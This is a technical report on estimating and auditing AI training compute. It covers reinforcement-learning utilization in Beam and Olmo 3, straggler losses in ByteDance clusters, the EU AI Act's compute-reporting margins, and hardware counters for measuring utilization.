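Reflection gives MFU and goodput for pre-training and midtraining but not for reinforcement learning. It counts rollouts, but it doesn't give the total number of tokens, so an outsider can't calculate the useful FLOP. A rough estimate shows how much this matters. Assume that the model reads one new token of input for each token it generates and that the trainer processes each generated token once. That takes 10 FLOP per active parameter for each generated token. With an average of 10,000 generated tokens, 100 million rollouts would take 2.3e23 FLOP, 0.4% of the peak capacity. With 100,000 tokens, they would take ten times as much, or 4%. (Both figures are low, because they leave out attention and the trainer's work on tool output.)

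The figure of over 100 million rollouts includes more than 80 million from twelve production jobs. The rest come from trial runs and a later stage in which Reflection merged two specialized versions of the model. An auditor has to match the rollouts with the chip-hours of the same jobs, or the result could be off by a fifth or more.

In a task with many turns, the model receives the whole conversation again at each turn, and a cache saves it from reprocessing most of the text. Reflection's cache supplied more than 94% of input tokens, but the uncached input still exceeded the generated tokens for much of the run. During those periods, total input must have been at least 16 times the output, and an auditor who counted only generated tokens would miss more than half of the forward-pass arithmetic. Some of the uncached input was text the system had already processed, because after each update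 to the model it had to process a rollout's earlier context again with the new parameters. A synchronous design would not have required this.

Chips process input much more efficiently than they generate output, because they can work on many input tokens at once. Reflection cautions that its token counts don't measure how much compute input takes relative to output. Still, in the 16-bit serving test described above, counting the eight input tokens for each output token would raise utilization from 0.4% to 4%, if none of the input came from the cache. A declared utilization for generation is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer specifies which tokens it counted.

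Unlike in pre-training, Reflection used full recomputation on the training chips, which adds about a third to their arithmetic but no useful FLOP.

Hardware failures probably explain little of the low utilization. Reflection recorded 99 failures in the main deployment, about one every seven hours. Only about 16% hit the trainer and forced the whole job to restart. The system could usually repair a failed group of generating chips while the rest kept working, although the interrupted rollouts had to start over. The system lost about 7% of the rollout groups in a batch to one large fault. Goodput is hard to define for such a system, because the trainer may make progress while hundreds of generating chips are down.

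The company should have much of the information needed for a better account. Reflection's software recorded which version of the model generated each token, so an auditor could use those records to count tokens by period. Combined with a log of how many chips served each purpose at each time, the records would considerably narrow the tenfold range above.

### Olmo 3: one recipe at two very different costs

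*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open language models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The models are much smaller than Beam, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but Ai2 gives utilization figures for generation and explains how its engineers improved them.

Ai2 tested each improvement in a two-hour benchmark on two machines with eight A100s each, one generating and one training. The results cover only the generating machine:

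| Software | Tokens per second | MFU | Share of memory bandwidth used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (from Olmo 2) | 881 | 0.30% | 13% |
| With continuous batching | 975 | 0.33% | 14% |
| With better threading | 1,358 | 0.46% | 20% |
| With in-flight updates | 2,949 | 1.01% | 43% |

Continuous batching starts a new rollout as soon as another finishes, instead of leaving its slot empty until the batch is complete. Olmo 3's responses averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of 32,000, so waiting for each batch to finish could have wasted up to 54% of the generating capacity. The gain in the benchmark was small, and Ai2's first version was slower than the old method until the team added a thread to keep the queue full. The largest gain came from in-flight updates, which load new parameters into the generating chips without waiting for their current rollouts to finish.

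The highest MFU in the table is 1%, which corresponds to 43% of the memory bandwidth. Perfect use of the bandwidth would have raised MFU to only about 2.3% with the same number of simultaneous rollouts. That 2.3% is a more useful upper limit for an auditor than the chip's peak FLOP/s. The limit would be higher if the developer generated more rollouts at once, so the auditor would also need to know that number.

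With an early version of Ai2's reinforcement learning software, one pass through the training tasks took 14 days on nine machines. After Ai2 added continuous batching and in-flight updates, a pass took seven days on five machines. At eight GPUs per machine, GPU time per pass fell from about 24,200 GPU-hours to 6,700. Ai2 also repeated its 7B training run with the newer software and got similar performance in six days instead of about 15.

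Both figures were honest, so an auditor who knew only the recipe would have had to accept either one. A developer that had quietly adopted the better software could declare the chip-hours the old software needed and have 72% of them to spare. The finished model would be about as good either way, so testing it would not reveal the difference.

### How much of the work is generation

For the 32B model, Ai2 used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train. It reports that the trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for data and estimates that generation took about five times as much compute as training. For the 7B model, it used 7 machines to generate responses and 2 to train, and estimates that generation took about 14 times as much compute as training.

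These ratios measure chip time in use, and Ai2 seems to have calculated the two in different ways. Seven generating machines for two training machines is a ratio of 3.5. If the training machines work only a quarter of the time, the ratio becomes 14, as Ai2 reported. The same calculation for the 32B model gives 10, but Ai2 reported 5. Elsewhere, Ai2 describes a typical 1,000-second step in which the trainer worked for 125 seconds. That would raise the ratios from 14 to 28 and from 10 to 20.

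Training accounts for most of the useful FLOP, though. It takes three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, so if the trainer uses every generated token once, generation accounts for only a quarter of the total. With generation taking 14 times as much chip time as training, the generating chips did about one fortieth as much useful arithmetic per working hour as the training chips. An auditor who applied a training MFU to the whole recipe would badly underestimate the chips it needed.

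Ai2 had little reason to make the trainer faster, because generation would have had to speed up more than eightfold before the trainer became the bottleneck. The team used the smallest setup that would fit the model in memory and did not try to optimize its speed. A low MFU on the training chips is therefore weak evidence of how fast they could have run.

A developer might be able to hide other work on the trainer while it waits, because these gaps are much longer than those within a pre-training step. In Ai2's typical step, the trainer was idle for almost 15 minutes at a time. For the 32B model, the trainer used 8 of 28 machines and waited 75% of the time, which amounts to 21% of the cluster's capacity. The developer would first have to move the main model out of the chips' memory, but 15 minutes may be long enough to make that worthwhile.

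Ai2 also spent 10% to 20% of its compute budget on evaluating models while it developed the 7B recipe. If a developer left evaluation out of its declaration, the compute used would look like slack. A developer could also hide other work by claiming more evaluation than it had done.

### The same rollouts at 3% and at 10%

Suppose a developer with a model like Beam declares 100 million rollouts that took 1e24 useful FLOP to generate, and an auditor confirms that number. The developer used GB300 chips, which peak at 2.25e15 FLOP/s, so one chip-hour could supply at most 8.1e18 FLOP.

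| End-to-end utilization | Chip-hours | Time on 8,576 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.1 million | 20 days |
| 10% | 1.2 million | 6 days |

If the developer achieved 10% utilization but declared 3%, it would have 2.9 million chip-hours left over, 70% of the declared total. At the 13% that Beam achieved in pre-training, those hours could supply 3.0e24 useful FLOP, three times what the rollouts used and nearly enough to pre-train another Beam.

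Both rates are plausible. Ai2's benchmark gave at most 1%, while Kang and colleagues' results imply roughly 8% for generation, including input processing, with a synchronous design and 15% with an asynchronous one. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) compares the FLOP used for generation with the total GPU-hours of each training step in a run on 32 GPUs. Each additional 1e18 FLOP of generation added 27.4 GPU-hours to a fixed 6.1 GPU-hours per step, which is 1.0e13 FLOP/s per GPU, or about 1% of an H100's peak. The GPU-hours also cover scoring and updating the model, so utilization during generation alone must have been higher.

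An auditor could narrow the range by replaying a sample of the declared rollouts on the same kind of chip. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* used this method to estimate the compute for its own experiments. It replayed 192 rollouts with the measured tool delays, running 48 at once on each engine as in the original training. The best result was 1,583 tokens a second per H100, which the paper used to calculate the GPU-hours an efficient run would need, excluding idle chip time.

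The difference between a replay estimate and the declared chip-hours is the waiting time. A small replay can't reproduce this waiting because it depends on the longest rollouts, the mix of tasks and how the chips are divided at each point in the run. For Olmo 3's 32B model, a replay could test the speed of the 20 generating machines, but confirming that the trainer was idle three quarters of the time would require Ai2's own logs.

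## ByteDance's clusters: time lost to stragglers

Chips also wait for one another in pre-training, but reports on single runs rarely show how much, because an MFU figure combines waiting with every other loss. The best evidence comes from ByteDance, whose engineers have measured the waiting in thousands of jobs. The time lost varies widely, even between jobs that ran on the same cluster with similar software.

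### How one slow chip holds up a job

A synchronized job runs only as fast as its slowest chip, so delays on different chips don't simply add up. If 999 of 1,000 chips finish their share of a training step in 10 seconds and one takes 12, the job loses a sixth of its capacity. If a second chip slows to 11 seconds, the loss stays the same because the job is already waiting for the 12-second chip. But replacing only the slowest chip would then recover just one of the two lost seconds.

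Delays can also spread before the end of the step. A slow chip holds up the others that share its layer, so their microbatch reaches the next pipeline stage late. That copy of the model then finishes late, and all the other copies wait for it.

### Simulating a job without stragglers

*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 3,079 pre-training jobs that ran on a ByteDance cluster from January to May 2024. Each job used at least 128 GPUs, and 3.6% used 5,000 or more. In about one in ten training steps, monitoring software recorded when each worker (a GPU and the process controlling it) started and finished its computations and its exchanges with other workers.

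These records show which operations were slow, but not how much time the job lost, because many operations overlap and a delay in one may not lengthen the step. To find the lost time, Lin and colleagues replayed each job in a simulator, removing the stragglers by giving all operations of the same type the same duration. For computation they used the average, because the usual problem was unevenly divided work, and dividing it evenly would give every worker the average. For communication they used the median, because a few very long network delays would have distorted the average. The simulator then started each operation as soon as the ones it depended on had finished.

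The slowdown, S, is the job's original length divided by its simulated length, and the share of GPU time wasted is 1 − 1/S. A job with a slowdown of 1.25 wastes 20% of its GPU time. To test the method, the team deliberately slowed one worker by three different amounts. The measured slowdowns were 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03, close to the simulator's estimates of 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. More than a tenth of the jobs lost at least 21.3% of their GPU-hours, and about 1% lost at least 45%.

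The true losses may be higher. The records don't show delays among chips that share a layer, and data problems limited the analysis to 38.2% of the cluster's jobs, or 56.4% of its GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues also left out every job that restarted more than 15 times. That rule removed jobs with persistent bugs, but it would also have removed a run like Llama 3.1 405B, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. The long runs that matter most in an audit may therefore be underrepresented.

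### What slowed the jobs

Faulty machines were rarely the main problem. In only 1.7% of the straggling jobs, a few bad workers caused more than half of the slowdown. Those jobs took about three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average straggling job.

Uneven pipeline stages were the most common cause of straggler slowdowns. In 39.3% of the jobs examined, the last stage accounted for at least half of the slowdown. This stage also scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. In a test with nine ordinary layers per stage, the scoring took more than nine times as long as one layer, and the last stage's forward pass took about twice as long as the average stage's. Moving layers to earlier stages made the job 9.9% faster but didn't remove the imbalance, partly because engineers can only move whole layers.

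Variation in text length affected 21.4% of the straggling jobs, which had an average slowdown of 1.34. As with Llama 3.1, chips that received longer texts had more attention to compute. One text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much attention arithmetic as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens each. Lin and colleagues made one job 23.9% faster by distributing the texts according to expected computing time.

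The third common cause was garbage collection, in which the programming language Python pauses the training job to free unused memory. Each pause lasts a few hundred milliseconds, but workers pause at different times. Suppose a step takes 5 seconds, and each of 1,000 workers pauses for 0.3 seconds once every 100 steps. Almost every step will then include at least one pause, so the job will lose about 6% of its time. If all the workers paused in the same step, it would lose 0.06%.

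ByteDance's engineers had written an option that synchronizes the pauses, and it made one job 12.6% faster. Few teams used it, because the right interval between pauses differs from job to job, and too long an interval can make a job run out of memory. So honest teams were losing time that a known fix could have saved, which for that one job was about 11% of its chip-hours.

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between a job's size and its slowdown. They suggest this is partly because engineers watch the largest jobs more closely, and partly because jobs with long texts, which suffer more from stragglers, tend to be smaller. An auditor therefore can't estimate how much time a run lost to stragglers from the number of chips it used.

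### Why other studies report larger losses

Two other studies give figures that seem much worse. Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *GREYHOUND*, examined 27 large jobs on a shared cluster in July 2024 and found that 16 (59%) had "fail-slows", faults that slow a job without stopping it. The average delay was 34.59%. Zhang and Shen (2025), in *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs*, estimated that stragglers wasted 24% of GPU resources.

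| | Lin and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Zhang and Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Used only for training | Shared with other work | 40 rented A100s |
| Jobs | 3,079 language-model jobs | 27 large training jobs | 350 small training jobs |
| Size of each job | 128 to over 5,000 GPUs | 512 to 1,024 GPUs | 4 to 12 workers |
| Compared with | The same job with work evenly divided | The job's normal speed | The average worker in each step |
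| Headline result | 10.4% of GPU-hours wasted | 34.59% average delay | 24% of GPU resources wasted |

The 34.59% and 10.4% figures differ partly because they are calculated differently. A job delayed by 34.59% has lost 26% of its lengthened running time. The 34.59% also describes only affected jobs, while the 10.4% covers all jobs, including those with almost no loss. The average straggling job at ByteDance had a delay of 28%, which isn't far below 34.59%. If the 11 unaffected jobs in Wu and colleagues' sample lost nothing, and all 27 were of similar size and length, the overall waste would be about 17%. The sample is also too small to estimate the share of affected jobs precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 75%, which just includes ByteDance's 42.5%.

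Differences between the clusters explain much of the remaining gap. ByteDance's cluster had ample network capacity, so jobs didn't slow one another down. On the cluster that Wu and colleagues studied, training shared the network with inference and other work, and congestion contributed to all 16 slow jobs. Among small test jobs, only 6 of the 392 confined to one machine had fail-slows, compared with 43 of the 107 that were spread over four machines and so depended on the network.

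The two studies also measured different kinds of slowness. Wu and colleagues studied temporary faults, which lasted 72 minutes on average in the large jobs. Their software detects changes in step time and treats the effects of garbage collection and uneven text lengths as normal fluctuation. In ByteDance's straggling jobs, most steps were about equally slow, so there was often no change to detect. A job on a busy shared cluster could have both kinds of loss, in which case either study's average would understate the total.

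Zhang and Shen's 24% is weak evidence about large language models. They mostly trained small image-recognition models, and found that the stragglers came from competition for processors and network bandwidth, not from GPU computation. Communication often took more than half of each step.

Other companies' results are just as varied. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4,096-GPU job at Tencent in which many steps took more than twice as long as expected. These slow steps wasted 7% of the job's compute, nearly 24,000 GPU-hours. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) reports that some machines at Amazon passed standard health checks but ran slowly in real training. Screening them out raised average utilization by up to 1.7 times and cut run-to-run variation in step time from 20% to 1%.

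### ByteDance at its fastest

ByteDance has also reported some of the highest utilization rates for large training jobs. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) reports an MFU of 55.2% for a 175-billion-parameter dense model on 12,288 A100-generation GPUs. Megatron-LM, the NVIDIA software that MegaScale is built on, reached 41.2% on the same number of chips. A developer that achieved the higher rate but declared the lower one could hide about a quarter of its capacity.

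Some of the improvement came from changing the model and training method rather than from running the same ones more efficiently. In a smaller test on 256 GPUs, the team raised MFU from 47.7% to 65.3%, a gain of 17.6 percentage points. Changes to the model's design contributed 5.6 of those points, and a training method that allowed larger batches contributed 3.0. Another developer might have good reasons to keep its original design and batch size, so an auditor shouldn't assume that every team could have reached ByteDance's rate.

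Jiang and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same job at ByteDance, with identical settings, had different MFUs. About 0.5% of machines were much slower than the rest, and the scheduler assigned machines at random. At eight GPUs per machine, a 128-GPU job would have about an 8% chance of getting at least one slow machine, while a 12,288-GPU job would get nearly eight slow machines on average. Once the team excluded the slow machines, the runs reached similar peak MFUs.

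MFU also fell gradually during some runs, as garbage collection and other irregular operations put the workers further out of step. Fixing the code largely stopped the decline. Wan and colleagues report that engineers' improvements during later training jobs raised MFU by a factor of 1.25 for a dense model and 1.58 for a mixture-of-experts model.

The gap between training systems can be even wider for mixture-of-experts models. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports that ByteDance's later software trained a 352-billion-parameter model 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM on 1,440 newer GPUs. A developer could use a difference that large to hide 47% of its capacity.

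ByteDance's results suggest a high but credible limit of about 54% on end-to-end utilization for a dense model. This comes from multiplying the 55.2% MFU by the 97% effective training time that Wan and colleagues reported for a later job. No single job is known to have achieved both, and the two figures come from different generations of chips. Llama 3.1 405B's end-to-end utilization was about 37%. If an auditor allowed for the possibility that Meta had matched ByteDance's best results, the slack would be 31%.

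The 97% doesn't include straggler losses, and incident records may not show them either. Over three months, ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents on its training platform, only 442 of which were for declines in MFU. A job that is slow from the start may never trigger an alert for declining MFU.

### Checking a claimed loss

A fleet's average straggler loss is a poor estimate of the loss in a single run. If an auditor allowed every ByteDance job a loss of 10.4%, a job that lost only 1% would have 9.5% of its capacity free for undeclared work, while a job that lost 45% would appear to be missing 39% of its capacity even if it had hidden nothing. The average is more useful for checking the whole fleet, where high and low losses partly cancel out, although a few very large runs can still dominate the total.

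For a single run, the developer's timing logs are better evidence. A log of step times can test a claim about temporary faults, since congestion or an overheating chip makes some steps take longer than others. If a developer says such faults wasted a quarter of the run's time, but nearly all the steps took 12 seconds, the explanation must be wrong.

A steady loss won't stand out in that log, so checking for one requires separate timings for each worker. Lin and colleagues found that a sample of a few steps is usually enough. ByteDance's monitoring system displays the workers as a grid and colors each one by how much it slows the job, so an overloaded pipeline stage would appear as a row and a faulty machine as an isolated spot. The type of operation that slows down also helps identify the cause. In ByteDance's software, garbage collection delays only the forward pass, while long texts slow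 the forward and backward passes by similar amounts.

Rerunning a few training steps with the declared settings and data should reproduce the time lost to uneven pipeline stages or text lengths, but not the time lost to network congestion months earlier.

Keeping detailed logs is practical even for large jobs. Zhou and colleagues recorded every operation on Tencent's chips while slowing training by less than 2%, and compressed the logs to 2.7 kilobytes per chip per step. At that rate, a 30-day job with 10,000 chips and 10-second steps would produce about 7 terabytes. But not every honest developer keeps such records. The operators of the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* had no record of speed at each step, and noticed slow machines only when they compared sessions.

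The developer could also falsify its logs. Lin and colleagues' simulator typically reproduced a job's actual step time to within 1.3%, so similar software could probably generate convincing timings for a slowdown that never happened. Measuring step times independently of the training software would make this harder. Wu and colleagues did this by recording the job's calls to the library that handles communication between chips and finding the pattern that repeated at every step. Their system slowed training by less than 1% and needed no changes to the training code, but an auditor would still have to make sure that the developer hadn't tampered with the system.

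## The EU's reporting rule and its margins of error

The EU's AI Act is the only law with official instructions for estimating training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

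The instructions are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Two formulas and a 30% margin

Developers can estimate their training compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture. The hardware-based formula is:

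C = N × L × H × U

The hardware-based approach estimates compute as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the seconds of use, H is each chip's peak FLOP/s and U is the average utilization. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The architecture-based approach multiplies the operations in one forward and backward pass by the number of passes. For large dense language models, the Commission accepts an estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

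A developer may also use another method, so long as the estimate is "in the providers' best judgement, accurate within an overall error margin of 30%". The 30% is a share of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be hard to get, for example before training has finished. Developers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

The margin applies only to compute that counts toward the total. A developer has to include the forward passes that generated private synthetic training data, even for samples it threw away. It may leave out recomputation, evaluations, failed experiments and the training of teacher or reward models. A report can therefore be accurate under the guidelines and still leave out much of the computation run on a cluster.

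Even a careful developer could make an error larger than 30% because of some details in the annex. The guidelines define U only as average GPU utilization over the duration of use. This should be end-to-end utilization, but developers usually have MFU at hand. Applying Beam's steady 21% MFU to its full 21.9 days would give 5.5e24 FLOP instead of 3.3e24. H and U must also refer to the same number format, as the DeepSeek-V3 figures showed.

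The short rule also has a problem: its test for when developers can ignore attention is one that every modern language model passes. According to a footnote, they can do so if the model has many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in a text. For texts of 131,072 tokens, that is about 11,000, and even small language models have millions of parameters.

The footnote probably should have compared text length with the model's width, because the ratio between them determines how much compute attention adds to the short rule's total. A developer that relied on the footnote and trained a model shaped like GPT-3 on texts of that length could leave out nearly half of its training compute, even if the full count includes only causal attention.

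One of the Commission's own examples shows how much an assumed utilization can distort an estimate. An unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours, and the Commission assumed 50% utilization to get 6.5e23 FLOP. By the short rule, the model would have needed 108 trillion tokens, three times the 36 trillion that is the most listed for any other language model. If it trained on 36 trillion tokens, its utilization was 16%, similar to the 14% implied by the chip-hours for Llama 3.1 8B. The Commission's estimate is therefore probably at least three times too high, unless the chip-hours included other work.

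### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, have them withdrawn from the market and fine developers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, days before the powers took effect, that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes that the office expects developers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic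 risk. Erben and colleagues note in their study for the Joint Research Centre that the Commission can use such requests to obtain the inputs to both formulas.

In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The 30% margin seems unchanged, since in May the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the July 2025 version.

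### Twofold and tenfold gaps

Erben and colleagues recommend more checking than the Commission requires. They want developers to report both a hardware-based and a recipe-based estimate, so that the regulator can compare them. The guidelines let developers choose one. (The study is the work of outside experts and doesn't represent the Commission's position.)

The value of the comparison depends on how closely honest estimates agree. Erben and colleagues say that the two methods differ by a factor of two at most, citing Epoch AI's 2022 guide to estimating training compute. In a separate comparison of 23 models, they found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If the larger estimate were never more than twice the smaller, an average ratio of 1.4 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 0.5. Some of the 23 pairs must therefore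 have differed by more than a factor of two, which contradicts the claimed maximum, even though the developers had all published the necessary details.

The study sets a much higher threshold for suspicion. It treats a difference between the estimates as evidence of non-compliance if it is implausibly large, which it puts at more than tenfold. For smaller differences, a regulator could still ask the developer to justify its inputs.

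Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two estimates can't detect fraudulent reports, because the developer supplies the information for both. To verify reports directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

The comparison is circular if the developer uses its MFU as U in the hardware-based formula. MFU is already a share of N × H, so N and H cancel out, leaving the recipe-based estimate. A developer that declared twice as many chips as it used would calculate half the MFU, and its two estimates would still agree exactly. The hardware-based estimate is an independent check only if U comes from measurements of the chips themselves.

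Cloud companies could help with part of this, since their billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But those records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run unless they also show how efficiently the chips ran. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other countries' cooperation. They also note that some AI developers and cloud providers are closely linked or the same company.

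### Where the 20% to 60% range comes from

For their range of 20% to 60% MFU in language-model training, Erben and colleagues cite the same guide, which Epoch AI published in January 2022. The guide doesn't actually give that range. It lists a mixture of measurements, assumptions and personal estimates:

| Utilization | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 10% | Subjective estimate for a project that makes little effort to optimize |
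| 25% | Subjective estimate for a large project that does try |
| 25% | GPT-3 |
| 30% to 75% | Image-processing networks on a single GPU |
| 33% | OpenAI's assumption for training on several GPUs |
| 39% | GShard, a mixture-of-experts model from Google |
| About 40% | A researcher's estimate for large language models on A100s |
| 43% to 52% | Language-model training by NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft researchers trying to maximize utilization |
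| 56.5% | LaMDA |
| Up to 62% | GSPMD, Google's system for dividing a model among chips |

The single-GPU figures come from Hobbhahn's experiments on a Tesla P100, a much older chip. Two networks in those experiments came out below 4%, probably because the software that counted operations missed some. An auditor can learn little from these results about large language models, which need thousands of chips that exchange data.

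Without the single-GPU tests and the 10% guess, the list runs from 25% to 62%, so "20% to 60%" was a fair summary of large runs at the time. But the list predates the H100's launch and includes only one mixture-of-experts model and no reinforcement learning on language models. It also doesn't show which figures include recomputation or downtime, so Erben and colleagues' label "MFU" is more precise than their source supports. More recent runs can fall well below the range, as Beam's 13% did.

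Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, now gives typical utilization rates of 30% to 50% for large distributed runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because hardware-based estimates usually require it to assume a utilization rate. An estimate that relies on such an assumption can still receive Epoch AI's highest confidence label, but that label allows a 90% confidence interval of up to a factor of three in either direction.

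### Who can meet a 30% margin

A developer should easily stay within the 30% margin of error, since a careful recipe-based estimate is normally off by only a few percent. If it prefers the hardware-based formula, it can use its own records of chip time and speed. Erben and colleagues expect every major developer to track both carefully because compute is expensive.

The hardware-based figure is harder to project before a run. Reflection's goodput rose from 73% to 92% after its late fixes, and few developers could predict such a change. But developers have normally settled the recipe before the run starts, so they can use the other formula.

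An outsider who knows only the chips and the duration usually can't guarantee a compute estimate within the 30% margin. If the outsider assumes 40% utilization, the estimate is within the margin only when the true rate is between 28% and 52%. No single guess covers the whole range from 20% to 60%, because the highest rate is three times the lowest and a margin of 30% either way covers only a factor of 1.86 (1.3 ÷ 0.7).

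Epoch AI's narrower utilization range of 30% to 50% fits within the margin around a 40% guess. An outsider who trusted that range might reasonably believe that an estimate based on 40% met the Commission's standard. For Trinity Large, which ran at about 10%, that estimate would be about four times the true figure.

### A run reported at 8e24 FLOP

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 8e24 FLOP, 20% below the EU threshold. The table shows how much that figure could vary under each margin.

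| Margin | What it measures | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Largest report that stays below 1e25 at the top of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Error the Commission accepts in a developer's own estimate | 5.6e24 | 1.04e25 | 7.7e24 |
| Twofold | Difference between methods that the study treats as normal | 4e24 | 1.6e25 | 5e24 |
| Tenfold | Difference beyond which the study sees evidence of non-compliance | 8e23 | 8e25 | 1e24 |

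Under all three margins, the true total could be above or below 1e25 FLOP. With the 30% margin, it could be 4% above the threshold even if the developer reported in good faith. The 2.4e24 FLOP beyond the reported figure would be about 70% of the compute used to pre-train Beam.

The other two rows cover the difference between the developer's and the regulator's estimates rather than the developer's error. If the regulator's hardware-based estimate were 1.6e25 FLOP, twice the reported figure, the model would appear to be well over the threshold, but a gap of that size wouldn't be unusual. If the estimate were 8e25 FLOP, the gap would only just reach the study's cutoff for non-compliance, even though the difference of 7.2e25 FLOP would be almost enough to train Llama 3.1 405B twice.

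Erben and colleagues also suggest combining the two estimates by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one estimate is 8e24, the mean passes 1e25 once the other exceeds 1.25e25, which is only 1.56 times the first. Their method would therefore put the model over the threshold at a much smaller gap than the tenfold difference they treat as suspicious. An annex to the study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure and would require the other estimate to exceed 1.33e25. The Commission's guidelines include neither average.

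### How tight the margins should be

Erben and colleagues defend loose margins partly because the threshold is only a first filter. The Commission can designate a model below 1e25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses none. Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. They argue that when thresholds are an order of magnitude apart, it matters little if a regulator mistakes a run of 2e25 FLOP for one of 4e25.

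Precise reporting also costs money. Because hardware in the largest clusters fails so often, Erben and colleagues consider logs for each GPU too unwieldy to submit and suggest that developers report averages instead.

The recipe-based method also raises confidentiality concerns, because it requires details of the architecture and the amount of training data, which developers often keep secret. Utilization is usually less sensitive. Erben and colleagues therefore favor the hardware-based method for regulation, even though it depends on utilization, the number outsiders find hardest to check.

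A tight margin could also lead to false accusations. A regulator who assumed 40% utilization and flagged every difference of more than twofold would suspect the developers of both Beam and Trinity Large, although nothing in their published figures suggests a false report.

These are good reasons to give an outsider's estimate a wide margin, but weaker reasons to give one to a developer that has its own records. A developer near the threshold has an incentive to underreport, and the phrase "best judgement" makes it hard to distinguish a convenient assumption from an honest one. If a developer used the full 30%, it could train a model with nearly 1.3e25 FLOP and report a figure just below 1e25. Doing this deliberately would violate the guidelines, because the margin is for real uncertainty, but the regulator would have to show that the developer knew the true figure was higher.

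If regulators acted only on tenfold differences, the effective threshold could rise from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend 1e26 as the official threshold because they think 1e25 captures too many models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 1e25 by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. Raising the threshold openly would be better than letting a loose margin have the same effect, because under a loose margin developers that reported accurately would face obligations that less careful ones avoided.

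Applying a single tenfold test to all training also seems to be a mistake, given the utilization records. If a regulator assumes 40% utilization and its estimate is ten times the recipe-based one, the chips must have run at 4%. None of the large pre-training runs described so far had an end-to-end utilization below about 10%, so they all would have passed a fivefold limit. But in reinforcement learning, generating text at 1% of peak can be normal, and assuming 40% could produce a fortyfold difference even if the developer reports honestly. The regulator would need separate chip-hours and recipes for each stage to apply a sensible limit to either.

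Even the 30% margin would be loose for an audit of chip capacity. If a developer overstated the useful FLOP in its recipe by the full margin and reported its utilization rate truthfully, 30% of the chip time it claimed to need would be free for other work.

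## Measuring utilization with chip counters and power readings

AI chips already produce power readings, and they have counters that record what their arithmetic units are doing. An auditor could use this evidence to measure utilization instead of guessing it. Accurate counters would remove most of the uncertainty if the auditor also knew the number format, while power readings would remove less. The main obstacle is that the chip's operator controls the software that reads both.

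### What a "GPU busy" percentage leaves out

The "GPU utilization" figure on monitoring dashboards is the share of time that at least one program is running on the chip. A program that constantly uses just one of an H100's 132 processing blocks therefore registers as 100%, the same as a program that uses all of them.

Pedersen and colleagues describe a team that was training a robot model on 256 H100s and had left a debugging option on. Every time the chips exchanged data, the option ran extra checks through the host processors, which left the matrix units (tensor cores) idle for most of each step. Removing it raised measured utilization 2.5-fold. The standard utilization percentage might have looked normal, because a chip waiting inside a communication routine still counts as busy. Until the team found the option, it was unknowingly using about two and a half times as much chip-time as the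 job needed.

### A counter for the matrix units

Pedersen and colleagues combine two readings that NVIDIA's data-center GPUs already provide:

Measured utilization = share of cycles with tensor cores active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The first term is the share of cycles spent on matrix arithmetic, and the second corrects for the chip running below its maximum clock speed. If an H100's tensor cores are active for 60% of cycles at 74% of the maximum clock speed, measured utilization is 44%. The calculation requires no information about the model.

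Collecting the readings also adds almost no overhead, while profiling each operation in detail adds far more. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for one monitoring system that profiles this way, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long.

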